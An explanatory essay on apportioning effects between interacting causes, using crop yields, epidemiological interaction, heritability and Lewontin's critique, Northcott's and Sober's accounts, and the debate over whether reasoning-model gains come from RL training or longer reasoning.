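# Dividing credit between interacting causes: heritability, growth accounting and the gains of reasoning models

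## What it means to divide an effect between two causes

Dividing an effect between causes means saying how much of it each one produced. When the causes act separately, this takes only simple arithmetic. If one tap runs 3 litres of water into a bath and another runs in 7, the first supplied 30% of the water. But many causes interact. Fertiliser does little for a dry field and a great deal for a wet one, so the question of what percentage of the harvest came from the fertiliser may have no answer, or one that depends on a convention.

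The question is old and comes up in several fields. Geneticists and psychologists argue over whether people differ because of their genes or their upbringing. Economists want to know whether a country's output grew because its firms had more capital (machines, buildings, equipment) or better technology. The question has recently come up about reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. They do much better in mathematics and science than earlier models, and researchers disagree over whether to credit their training or the length of their reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, gives most of the credit to length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, had earlier split the credit roughly evenly, using much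 the same data.

### Reasoning models in brief

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Many then add reinforcement learning (RL) training, and the model from which this stage starts is called the base model. During RL training, the model attempts a problem, a verifier scores the result, for instance by checking the final answer, and software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model as a policy π(a | h), the probability of taking action a, typically the next token, given the history h of everything written so far. The reward often comes only at the end of a long chain of actions.

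Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model produces in working towards an answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extra steps help if they break the problem down correctly, but a long answer can also contain long mistakes. RL training and reasoning length are harder to separate than fertiliser and water, because RL-trained models tend to write longer and longer outputs. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes this tendency as adding substantially to the computation needed for training and use. Anyone who compares a base model with its RL-trained successor has therefore usually changed both the training and the reasoning length.

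### Four yields and two orders

The difficulty is easiest to see in a case where nothing is hidden. Take an invented crop, with yields in any convenient unit.

| | No water | Water |
|---|---|---|
| **No fertiliser** | 10 | 14 |
| **Fertiliser** | 12 | 30 |

A four-cell table gives the outcomes with neither cause, with each alone and with both. In Y00, Y10, Y01 and Y11, the first index stands for fertiliser and the second for water, so Y10 = 12 is the yield with fertiliser alone. For reasoning models, the first index will stand for RL training and the second for long reasoning.

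Fertiliser and water together raise the yield by 20 units, from 10 to 30. If a farmer adds fertiliser first, the yield rises from 10 to 12, and water then raises it to 30. If the farmer waters first, the yield rises from 10 to 14, and fertiliser then raises it to 30.

| Order | Fertiliser's part | Water's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser, then water | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |
| Water, then fertiliser | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |

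Both farmers calculated correctly, both accounts add up to 20, and the fields end in the same state. But fertiliser is credited with 10% of the gain in one account and 80% in the other, and the four yields give no reason to prefer either order.

The gap between the accounts has an exact size. Fertiliser's effect when added last is Y11 − Y01, and its effect when added first is Y10 − Y00. Subtracting one from the other gives

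(Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

The right-hand side is the interaction. Here it is 30 − 12 − 14 + 10 = 14, which is the difference between fertiliser's two effects, 16 and 2. The formula treats the causes alike, so 14 is also the difference between water's two effects, 18 and 4. The two orders therefore agree only when the interaction is zero. The causes are then additive, meaning that each changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the state of the other. If the yield with both inputs had been 16, fertiliser would have added 2 units and water 4 in either order, giving them shares of one third and two thirds.

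Climate modellers face the same problem with real quantities. In *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021) consider how much of the warmth of the Pliocene, a period about 3 million years ago, came from extra carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. They can fill all four cells because a climate model lets them set each condition as they choose. They cite R. A. Fisher's 1926 agricultural field experiments as an early use of this design. They call the two orders of changing the conditions equally valid, and note that the two generally give different answers.

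One response is to report the interaction separately: 2 units for fertiliser, 4 for water and 14 for the combination. Climate modellers have used this method since the 1990s. It shows where most of the gain lies, but Lunt and colleagues point out that the figures depend on the starting point. A farmer who starts with the full yield of 30 loses 16 units by removing only fertiliser and 18 by removing only water. Those losses are 80% and 90% of the gain, or 170% in all, so an interaction of −14 is needed to bring the total back to 20. Averaging the two orders removes the dependence on the starting point and gives fertiliser 9 units and water 11, though adding fertiliser doesn't raise the yield of any field in the example by 9 units.

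Farmers can still know what fertiliser does in their own fields. It adds 2 units in the dry field and 16 in the irrigated one, so each farmer can decide what to buy. A problem arises only when someone wants a single percentage for fertiliser's share of the effect.

### The choice of scale

Interaction also depends on how one measures the outcome. Suppose the yields were 10 with neither input, 20 with fertiliser, 30 with water and 60 with both. In raw units the interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20, and fertiliser accounts for 20% of the gain if added first and 60% if added last. But fertiliser doubles the yield with or without water, and water triples it with or without fertiliser. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero (log 2 + log 3 = log 6). Fertiliser's share is then log 2 / log 6, or 39%, and water's is 61%, in either order.

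Schwartz (2006), in *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction*, recounts a dispute in psychiatry over whether two causes of depression interact. In a 1978 study, George Brown and Tirril Harris examined stressful life events and problems with intimacy. The risk of depression was 1% for people with neither, 10% with stressful events alone, 3% with intimacy problems alone and 32% with both. Brown and Harris added the separate increases of 9 and 2 percentage points to the starting 1%, which predicts a risk of 12% for people with both. The observed 32% was far higher, so they concluded that the causes interact. Christopher Tennant and Paul Bebbington reanalysed the figures as ratios. Stressful events multiply the risk by 10 and intimacy problems multiply it by 3, which predicts 30%. Because this is close to the observed 32%, they saw no support for an interaction. Schwartz judges both conclusions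 correct, given the assumption that each pair of researchers made but did not state.

Such conflicts are not accidents of particular data. Suppose that four positive outcomes were free of interaction on both scales. Then Y11 = Y10 + Y01 − Y00, and also Y11 × Y00 = Y10 × Y01. Putting the sum into the product and rearranging gives

(Y10 − Y00) × (Y01 − Y00) = 0,

so at least one of the causes does nothing on its own. Whenever both causes have some effect alone, there must be an interaction in raw units, in logarithms, or in both.

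*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often the choice of scale matters in genetics. It used records from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to test whether polygenic scores (predictions of a trait that add up many small genetic effects) work differently in men and women. Across 32 traits, there were 188 statistically significant interactions on the usual scales. Of these, 23% lost significance when the traits were converted to logarithms, and 46% lost it under at least one of the power transformations tested. Height is the clearest case. Men are taller on average, so a variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres in men, and an interaction that is very strong in centimetres is no longer significant in logarithms. Losing significance doesn't show that the effects are exactly additive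 on the new scale, but it is enough to undermine many claims that genes "work differently" in the two sexes. For testosterone, the interaction largely persisted under every transformation.

Choosing a scale on which the interaction vanishes does not settle how to divide the effect, because different scales of this kind can give different shares. In the original crop, logarithms do not make the yields of 10, 12, 14 and 30 additive, but other increasing scales do. If the four yields are scored as 0, 1, 2 and 3, their ranking is preserved, the separate effects add up to the combined effect (1 + 2 = 3), and fertiliser's share is a third. Scores of 0, 9, 10 and 19 also preserve the ranking and are additive, but they give fertiliser 47%, while scores of 0, 1, 99 and 100 give it 1%. Additivity on a scale guarantees that the order in which the causes are added does not affect their shares on that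 scale, but it gives no reason to prefer the scale.

The reason for choosing one scale over another has to come from a theory of how the causes work or from the purpose of the inquiry. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer in which the risk, relative to people with neither exposure, was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times for people with both. Multiplying the two relative risks predicts 221 for people with both exposures, while adding the excess risks predicts 30.9, and the observed figure did not differ significantly from the additive prediction. Berrington de González and Cox see no way to choose between the scales on biological grounds. But the investigators wanted to learn whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. For that purpose the number of extra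 cancers matters, so the additive scale is the right one. On that scale, smoking added about as much risk for asbestos workers as for anyone else.

Researchers often know less about their scale than this. Psychologists, for instance, measure memory through a score, and nobody knows how the score corresponds to memory itself. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. They also gave 100 psychologists and students plots of invented experiments, and only four recognised an interaction that a change of scale could remove. The same problem applies to language model test scores, since a rise from 50% to 60% need not reflect the same improvement in ability as a rise from 85% to 95%.

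### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions remain under every change of scale that keeps larger outcomes larger. Suppose we change one number in the original crop example, so that fertiliser scorches dry plants and lowers their yield from 10 to 8, while it still raises the yield on watered land from 14 to 30. For any increasing rescaling f, f(8) − f(10) is negative and f(30) − f(14) is positive. Additivity would require these two differences to be equal, so no such rescaling can remove the interaction.

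Real examples of such reversals exist, although Berrington de González and Cox describe them as relatively rare. In the Million Women Study, a large British cohort, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of women who had never used it. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk. No scale makes the therapy's effect the same in both groups, and an average would describe neither. Berrington de González and Cox also warn that researchers who counted only reversals as interaction would overlook important cases in which a cause works much better in one condition than in another.

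The case where a cause has no effect in one condition falls between the two kinds. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. The genetic variant does great harm on a normal diet and, in the ideal case, none on a diet low in phenylalanine. A normal diet is harmless to people without the variant. Rescaling cannot remove this interaction either, because two equal outcomes stay equal on any scale. If the causes are added one at a time, whichever is added last gets all of the harm. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" because the classification depends on an effect being exactly zero, which data can rarely establish. A real effect can look like zero, for example, on a test so hard that everyone fails or so easy that everyone passes.

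### Undefined, conventional and unmeasured shares

A request for shares can go wrong in three ways, and the remedy differs for each.

A cause's share of an effect is undefined when the question doesn't specify a comparison that could answer it. When the causes interact, "How much of the extra 20 units is due to fertiliser?" has no answer unless the speaker names an order for adding the causes or some other rule. Better measurement would not help, since all four yields are already known. Sometimes one combination of causes cannot exist. An organism with genes and no environment develops no trait, so there is no height that its genes alone would have produced. The only option then is to ask a different question, such as how a given change in the environment would affect organisms with these genes.

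A share is defined only by convention when reasonable rules give different numbers for it. "Fertiliser's share when added last, in raw units" is a definite 80%, and it misleads only if someone drops the qualifying words and repeats the 80% as a fact about fertiliser. A convention can still be useful, because people who must split a bill or a profit need some rule, and they can judge it by its fairness without assuming that it measures a hidden quantity.

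Finally, a share or an effect can be clearly defined but unmeasured because nobody has observed one of the cells. If no farmer has ever grown the crop with water and without fertiliser, then Y11 − Y01 has a definite value that nobody knows, and growing one more plot would reveal it. Part of the dispute over reasoning models is of this kind. How much better an RL-trained model does than its own base model when both use the same number of tokens is quite a precise question, and Ord thinks that people inside the leading AI companies could easily find the answer. Outsiders often lack access to the base model or are not sure which model it was. When they compare successive releases instead, they count every other improvement between the two as if it came from RL training.

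## Dividing variation in a population: heritability and Lewontin's critique

Geneticists who study people also have cells missing from their tables, because nobody can raise copies of one child in every kind of home and observe what the same genes produce in each. Many researchers have therefore estimated how much of the variation in a trait across a population goes with genetic differences between people. This percentage is called heritability. It looks like the genes' share of the trait, and biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s over what, if anything, we can infer from it about causes.

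### What the analysis of variance computes

Heritability comes from the analysis of variance, a statistical method that splits the variation of a trait in a population into parts assigned to different factors and their interaction. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) traces the method to R. A. Fisher's work of 1918 and illustrates it with an invented population of plants. Each plant has one of two genotypes (genetic types) and grows at one of three temperatures. Each combination has the same number of plants, and the table gives their heights.

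| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| **Genotype 2** | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| **Mean** | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The six heights have a mean of 15 and a variance of 41.7. The genetic part is the variance of the two genotype means, 10 and 20. Each lies 5 units from 15, so the genetic variance is 25. The temperature means of 10, 15 and 20 have a variance of 16.7. Heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total variance, here 25/41.7, or 60%, and temperature accounts for the other 40%. This is broad-sense heritability, which counts all genetic differences. Breeders mostly use a narrower version, limited to variation from the gene variants that parents transmit to their offspring.

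The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), wrote the underlying model as an equation for one individual:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

Y is the individual's trait and m is the population mean. G is the mean of everyone with the same genotype, and E is the mean of everyone in the same environment. GE, the interaction, is the average deviation from m for that combination of genotype and environment, minus the separate deviations of G and E from m. Measurement error and random accidents of development make up e. For example, a plant of genotype 2 at temperature 3 is 25 units tall, which is 10 above the population mean. Its genotype's mean and its temperature's mean are each 5 above, so nothing is left for GE or e. Squaring each kind of deviation and averaging over the population gives the variances, which add up to the total variance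 if genotypes and environments are independent.

### Fisher, Hogben and the IQ dispute

Fisher and the embryologist and statistician Lancelot Hogben meant different things by gene–environment interaction. Tabery's *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) traces the difference to the problems each man was trying to solve. Fisher wanted to partition the contributions of nature and nurture to variation in a population, and he encountered interaction as a statistical quantity in that work. Hogben wanted to know how genotype and environment act together as an organism develops, and how this generates variation.

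Lu and Bourrat recount that Hogben raised a problem in a letter to Fisher in the 1930s. If genotypes respond differently to the environment, a heritability of x% does not imply that a trait's variance would fall by x% if there were no genetic differences. Fisher eventually replied that he saw the point, and that the analysis of variance considers only additive effects.

The issue became public in 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article asking how much IQ and school achievement could be raised. According to Steven Rose's commentary, printed with a 2006 reprint of Lewontin's paper, Jensen reasoned that because IQ scores had a heritability of about 80%, the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was too large for environmental differences to explain and must be genetic. Others inferred from the high heritability of IQ that spending more on the education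 of low-scoring groups would do little good. Lewontin mainly criticised this second inference. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, place Lewontin's paper within his long campaign against biological determinism.

### From causes to deviations

Lewontin began by separating two questions that people confuse when they set nature against nurture. The first is which of two alternative causes is at work. A doctor may need to know, for example, whether a disorder comes from one rare gene variant or from many common ones acting with the environment, and that question can have an answer. The second is how much each cause contributed when several acted jointly. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes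 of mortar and brick. He thought it even more absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his surroundings.

Scientists had responded by asking about deviations from the average instead. Lewontin complains that they had replaced the object of study almost without noticing. The genetic and environmental terms in his equation are both averages of the trait. For plant height, they are in units of height and contain no measurement of genes or temperature. The environmental term may be small because all the plants grew at nearly the same temperature, or because temperature hardly affects them. Anyone thinking of changing the temperature needs to know which it is, but can't tell from the equation. The equation also balances whatever the biology, because GE and e include everything the other terms leave out.

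Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, shares the worry but thinks Lewontin's own examples don't clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors. In Taylor's view, they make it look too easy to infer the genetic and environmental factors behind observed differences between varieties and locations.

Lewontin thought that biologists should study the norm of reaction, which is the table or curve giving the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. The two rows of heights in the plant table are parallel norms of reaction, with genotype 2 being 10 units taller at every temperature. But norms of reaction can cross. Lewontin sketches two genotypes that both grow taller as the temperature rises. The first is taller in the cold, the second is taller in the heat, and their average heights over the whole range are equal. In a population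 that lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance would show a strong genetic effect and very little interaction. Over the full range of temperatures, it would show a strong interaction but no overall genetic effect.

The result is therefore local, since it depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population. Lewontin considered the reply that every sample is imperfect and thought it missed the point. A larger sample from the same population would give better estimates of that population's variances, but it would not show what traits its genotypes would produce in environments where they are rare.

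### The same causes in different populations

A small example shows how much the result can depend on the population. Suppose that a trait has the value 20 in individuals who have both a certain gene variant and a certain environment, and 10 in everyone else. In the notation of the four-cell table, with the variant first and the environment second, Y00 = Y10 = Y01 = 10 and Y11 = 20. Neither cause has any effect without the other, and each adds 10 when the other is present, so the two causes have identical roles in the table.

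If the variant occurs in 50% of the population and the environment independently occurs in 90%, then 45% of individuals have both, so the mean is 14.5 and the variance is 24.75. Carriers average 19 and non-carriers 10, so the genetic variance is 20.25, or 82% of the total. Individuals in the environment average 15 and the others 10, so the environmental variance is 2.25, or 9%. The remaining 9% is interaction. If the variant instead has a frequency of 90% and the environment 50%, the genetic share is 9% and the environmental share is 82%.

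For a variant with frequency p and an environment with frequency q, the shares are

- genetic: q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)
- environmental: p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)
- interaction: (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

| Variant | Environment | Genetic share | Environmental share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
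| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The causes work the same way in all five populations. The more common cause always gets the smaller share of the variance, because a factor that nearly everyone has does little to distinguish one individual from another. Even the interaction's share ranges from 0% to 82%.

In the last population the heritability is 100%, but removing the environment would bring every individual down to 10. Phenylketonuria is roughly similar in places where nearly everyone eats a normal diet, because almost all the variation in harm is then associated with the genetic variant. Lewontin similarly argued that if high heritability meant the environment could not help, all inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

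Jensen's inference about groups also fails. If two populations both have the variant at 50%, and the environment occurs in 90% of one and 80% of the other, heritability is 82% in the first and 67% in the second. But the difference between their means, 14.5 and 14, is entirely environmental.

The equation for one individual also fails to show what the variant does. In the population with 82% heritability, the variant has no effect in a carrier who lacks the environment, but that carrier's genetic term is +4.5 because carriers average 4.5 above the mean. The carrier's trait is 10, which is 4.5 below the mean. Individuals without the environment also average 4.5 below the mean, so the environmental term is −4.5, and GE must be −4.5 for the three terms to sum to −4.5.

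### Removing a source of variation

For the plants in the table, heritability measures how much of the variation in height would disappear if every plant had the same genotype. If every plant had genotype 1, the heights would be 5, 10 and 15, with a variance of 16.7. If every plant had genotype 2, they would be 15, 20 and 25, with the same variance. Either change cuts the original variance of 41.7 by 60%, which is the heritability. Lu and Bourrat conclude that heritability has a causal reading in such cases, provided that the effects are additive and that genotype and environment are independent.

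Lu and Bourrat then change the second row of the table to 27, 20 and 13, so that genotype 2 now does worst in the environment where genotype 1 does best. The total variance is 49.7, of which 25 is genetic, 0.7 environmental and 24 interaction, so the heritability is 50.3%. The variance would fall by 66.4% if every plant had genotype 1, but by 34.2% if every plant had genotype 2, which illustrates Hogben's problem. The average of the two reductions is again 50.3%, but Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average is useful, since the two changes are separate interventions. Like the average of the two orders for the crop, it does not describe any change that somebody could make.

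The environmental figure is even more misleading. Temperature accounts for about 1% of the variance in the second table, yet growing all the plants at a single temperature could change the variance greatly. At the first temperature the heights are 5 and 27, so the variance would be 121, more than twice the original. At the third temperature the heights are 15 and 13, and the variance would be 1. In 1974 Lewontin criticised Jensen for describing the genetic variance as the variation that would be left if the environment were held constant, and pointed out that fixing one source of variation can raise the total. To predict the effect, one has to know the norms of reaction, how common each genotype and environment is now, and which of them will remain.

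### Can one assume additivity?

If norms of reaction are parallel, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so most of these problems disappear and a result from one population is evidence about others. Lewontin therefore examined the reasons researchers gave for assuming additivity, and rejected four of them.

Some appealed to simplicity, claiming that separate effects usually explain most of what we see and that interactions are minor corrections. Lewontin called this a prejudice. He argued that in many systems the separate effects are large at first but shrink as the system approaches equilibrium, until interactions dominate. His example was natural selection, which uses up the additive part of genetic variance, though he admitted that it was unclear how this carries over to genes and environment.

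Others defended additivity as a first approximation, comparing it to using a straight line to approximate a curve near a chosen point. Lewontin replied that this analogy supports his argument, because the line is accurate only near that point, and the analysis of variance is likewise accurate only near the population mean.

A more empirical defence is that researchers have tested for interaction and found little. But they have usually tested a narrow range of environments. Many organisms develop in much the same way across the conditions their species has usually met, which is called canalisation. Outside that range, both genetic and environmental differences matter more. Finding little interaction in the usual conditions is therefore weak evidence that there is little in unusual ones.

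There is also a statistical problem with concluding that effects are additive because a test for interaction is not statistically significant, as researchers in human behaviour genetics commonly did. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (Wahlsten, 1990) compared several simple models in which heredity and environment interact, and found that the analysis of variance often fails to detect the interaction, because it has much less power to detect interactions than separate effects. For example, suppose that a gene variant adds 10 units in one environment and 5 in another, and that a study has equal numbers of individuals with and without the variant in each environment. The variant's average effect is 7.5, and the interaction is the difference between its two effects, which is 5. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting the four group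 means, while the average effect is half of such a combination, so random error is twice as large for the interaction. Relative to random error, the average effect is therefore three times as large as the interaction, and a study would need nine times as many individuals to detect the interaction equally well.

Wahlsten also warned against transforming the data until the interaction shrinks. A new scale can make the effects look additive, as rescaling the crop yields did, but it changes the causal model and may hide relationships that are useful in practice.

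Lewontin also thought that some people assumed near-additivity because it suited the conclusion they wanted. Jensen had drawn hypothetical norms of reaction for IQ in which the lines never cross and spread apart as the environment becomes richer. If these norms were correct, better schooling for everyone would widen the genetic differences in IQ. Lewontin said there was no evidence for them.

Lewontin had evidence of the opposite for a simpler trait. In 1944 Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published data on how well larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. They used strains with two identical copies of a fourth chromosome taken from a wild population. Lewontin redrew their results as norms of reaction, with one line for each strain. A few strains survived poorly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. In most of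 the others, survival changed with temperature by very different amounts, and many of the lines cross. He also cited earlier work on plants by Clausen, Keck and Hiesey that found considerable non-additivity.

These experiments show that additivity is not a safe assumption even for larval survival, but they don't show how often it holds for human traits. Lewontin acknowledged that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can test one genotype in many environments. So neither side has much direct evidence about IQ. This is a bigger problem for anyone who uses heritability to predict the effects of a policy, because those predictions depend on additivity.

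Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance could help to predict how fast selection would change a population, or to reconstruct the population's past, though even these uses require dividing the genetic part of the variance further. For other purposes, he urged his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities." More than thirty years later, Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, still found several of Lewontin's points correct and under-appreciated.

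### Local causes

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability against Lewontin in a series of papers, and Oftedal (2005) examines his case in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*. Sesardic argues that a local result can still be causal. In his view, if genetic differences affect a trait in the conditions where a population lives, they cause some of the trait's variation there, whether or not they would do so elsewhere.

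Oftedal agrees, and thinks that Lewontin and Sesardic have different concepts of genetic causation. The difference is based on the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a key and a computer's cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause, and the wiring and software that give it this effect are structuring causes. Sesardic treats this background as fixed and asks which differences trigger differences in the trait. Lewontin is concerned that the background may change, as it does when a government reforms its schools.

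This seems to me the right way to see the invented trait as well.

In the population with 82% heritability, the variant causes most carriers to differ from non-carriers, but we cannot predict from the 82% what would happen if the environment became rare.

Sesardic's other claims are weaker. He holds that one can extend a heritability estimate to similar environments without assuming additivity. Oftedal replies that for a trait like IQ nobody knows which environments are similar, since families of the same social class may differ in very important ways. Sesardic also holds that additivity is common in human behaviour, and cites several researchers who had trouble finding interactions. Oftedal objects that some of them had assumed they could ignore interactions. Wahlsten's result weakens this evidence further, because studies of ordinary size would often miss real interactions.

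As an example of heritability's usefulness, Sesardic cites cancer research, where it can help pick out factors worth investigating. Oftedal finds this plausible, because a local result is enough for someone looking for leads. Oftedal concludes that Lewontin exposed serious limitations in the method but went too far in calling it useless and unable to trace genetic causes.

### Genes that shape environments

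So far we have assumed that genotype and environment are independent, but in human populations they often aren't. The total variance then contains another term, twice the covariance between genotype and environment, which is positive when genotypes that raise a trait tend to occur in environments that also raise it. Researchers have to decide whether to count this term as genetic.

Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss three ways covariance between genes and environment can arise. In the passive kind, parents with high IQs pass on their genes and provide a home that helps their children's intelligence develop. Most writers count this as environmental, because the child's own genes did not produce the home. In the reactive kind, other people respond to a genetic trait. The standard example, from Christopher Jencks and colleagues, is a country that refuses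 to send red-haired children to school, so that genes for red hair lower reading scores. In the active kind, individuals choose their surroundings. Lynch and Bourrat imagine children whose genes make them enjoy the smell of books. These children surround themselves with books, read more and do better in IQ tests.

Many writers call the effect of the red-hair policy environmental, while some count the effect of choosing one's own environment as genetic. Lynch and Bourrat argue that this is inconsistent, because in both cases a genetic difference changes the environment, which changes the trait. They would include the covariance in heritability whenever it originates in the individual's own genotype. If classmates bully red-haired children and this lowers their IQ scores, the effect therefore adds to the heritability of IQ. Lynch and Bourrat accept this, and say it seems wrong only because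 people associate heritability with what nobody can change or be blamed for.

Their rule is consistent, but it makes heritability an even worse guide to policy. If a country kept red-haired children out of school, the resulting difference in reading scores could be highly heritable, yet the country could remove it by letting those children in. Lewontin described a similar case, in which genes affect skin colour, skin colour leads to discrimination in hiring, and discrimination lowers income. In the equation, this would appear as heritability for economic success.

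The correct way to treat the covariance depends on what causes it, which the data alone cannot show. Lu and Bourrat make the groups in their additive table unequal, so that genotype and temperature are correlated. The usual calculation then gives a heritability of 58.1%. If temperature influences genotype, or something else influences both, removing the genetic differences would reduce the variance in height by 57.8%. If genotype influences which temperature a plant grows at, the reduction would be 58.6% or 57.8%, depending on which genotype remained. The differences are tiny in this example.

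### Partitioning the norms of reaction

Some biologists now apply the method Lewontin attacked, dividing variance, to the norms of reaction he preferred to study. Researchers can estimate these norms by raising known genotypes in known environments. De Villemereuil and Chevin (2025), in *Partitioning the phenotypic and genetic variances of reaction norms*, divide the variance of the norms into three parts. The first comes from the average norm, which is how the trait changes with the environment after averaging over genotypes. The second comes from genetic differences between the norms, and the third is variation that neither genotype nor the measured environment predicts. De Villemereuil and Chevin then split the heritable genetic part into differences in the average level of the trait and differences in how genotypes respond to the environment. They can also estimate how much of the average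 response comes from the slope of the curve and how much from its curvature.

In Lu and Bourrat's second table, the average heights at the three temperatures are 16, 15 and 14, so the average norm is almost flat and accounts for a variance of only 0.7. Genetic differences between the norms account for the other 49, of which 25 comes from differences in average height and 24 from differences in response to temperature. This division shows that temperature matters a good deal to both genotypes, although its effects nearly cancel on average.

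Even so, the genetic share depends on a convention. De Villemereuil and Chevin count the interaction as genetic, which makes the genetic share of the variance in this table 99%. They note that other biologists count it as environmental, which would lower the share to 50%. Their method also assumes that genotype and environment are uncorrelated, and its results depend on how common each environment is. But a researcher who has estimated the norms can repeat the calculation for a different mix of the same environments.

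### Choosing what to change

The philosopher Robert Northcott objects to using the analysis of variance as a measure of causal strength even where there is no interaction at all. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), proposes to measure the strength of a cause by

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W),

where E is the level of the effect, C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is a stated alternative and W stands for the background conditions. The second term is a counterfactual, meaning what the outcome would have been had the cause been different. For fertiliser in the original crop, compared with none, the formula gives its effect when added first (2) or added last (16), depending on whether W includes water.

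Northcott's example has three fertilisers, with average plant heights of 80, 50 and 20, and three breeds, with averages of 55, 50 and 45. The effects are additive, and a third of the plants have each fertiliser and each breed. Fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance between the groups. Suppose that for the same money a farmer can either raise the proportion of plants on the best fertiliser from a third to 40%, with the rest split equally between the other two, or switch every plant to the best breed. The new fertiliser mix raises the average height from 50 to 53, and the new breed raises it to 55. The breed is therefore the better buy, even though fertiliser accounts for almost all of the variance. If the same money could put half the plants on the best fertiliser, with the rest again split equally, the average would rise to 57.5 and fertiliser would be the better buy.

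The analysis of variance cannot give this advice, because it uses only the mixture the farmer already has. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott 2006) considers repairing the method by applying it to a whole set of possible populations, but this would still produce a single answer, when the right choice depends on the available alternatives. The method also concerns how much plants differ in height, which would suit a farmer who wanted them all to be the same height, but this farmer wants taller plants.

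Northcott's measure does not produce a single percentage, and it requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Northcott replies that every controlled experiment relies on such estimates. This is a good answer for crops, since a farmer can plant another plot. It helps less with human traits, where researchers turned to variance partly because they could not run the experiment. Northcott also applies the measure to individual plants, even though most biologists think it is meaningless to ask whether genes or environment contributed more to one plant's height.

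## Dividing a single outcome: contribution and difference

Most biologists reject the question about one plant, but physicists answer a question of the same form about a single particle. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted in 1994), explains the contrast by distinguishing how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made.

### Particles, people and cannons

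Suppose that gravity and electricity both act on a charged particle. Newton's law of gravity gives one force and Coulomb's law of electricity gives the other. The equation F = ma then converts each force into an acceleration. If gravity alone would produce 6 m/s² and electricity alone 4 m/s² in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 10 m/s², and gravity contributed 60% of that. Here, as Sober notes, the two questions seem interchangeable. Without gravity the acceleration would have been 4, so gravity made a difference of 6, which is also what it contributed. (Percentages can look odd even in this case. If the forces pull in opposite directions, the acceleration is 2 and gravity's share is 300%, although each contribution is still perfectly clear.)

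Jane, who is 160 cm tall, needed both genes and an environment to have any height, just as the plant did. Her height could still be divided between them if people grew as Sober imagines, by accumulating "height particles", some supplied by their genes and some by their environment. If Jane had 160 of these, each adding a centimetre, and 100 came from her genes, then her genes contributed 62.5% of her height. Human bodies don't grow this way, so the question of how much of Jane's height her genes contributed has no answer.

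Sober's condition for dividing an outcome into contributions is that the causes act in a common currency. Each must supply some amount of the same thing, as two taps supply water. Forces acting on a particle meet this condition because each gives it an acceleration.

A cannon does not meet it. The distance a cannonball travels depends on the angle of the barrel and the amount of gunpowder. If we ignore air resistance and assume that the ball's energy is proportional to the powder, the range over level ground is

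R = k × P × sin 2θ,

where P is the amount of powder, θ is the angle and k is a constant. With k = 1,000 metres, 2 units of powder and an angle of 45°, the ball travels 2,000 metres. We know everything relevant about this shot, but we can't say how many of the metres came from the angle. With no powder the ball stays in the barrel, and with the barrel flat on the ground it has no range, so each cause accounts for all 2,000 metres when added last.

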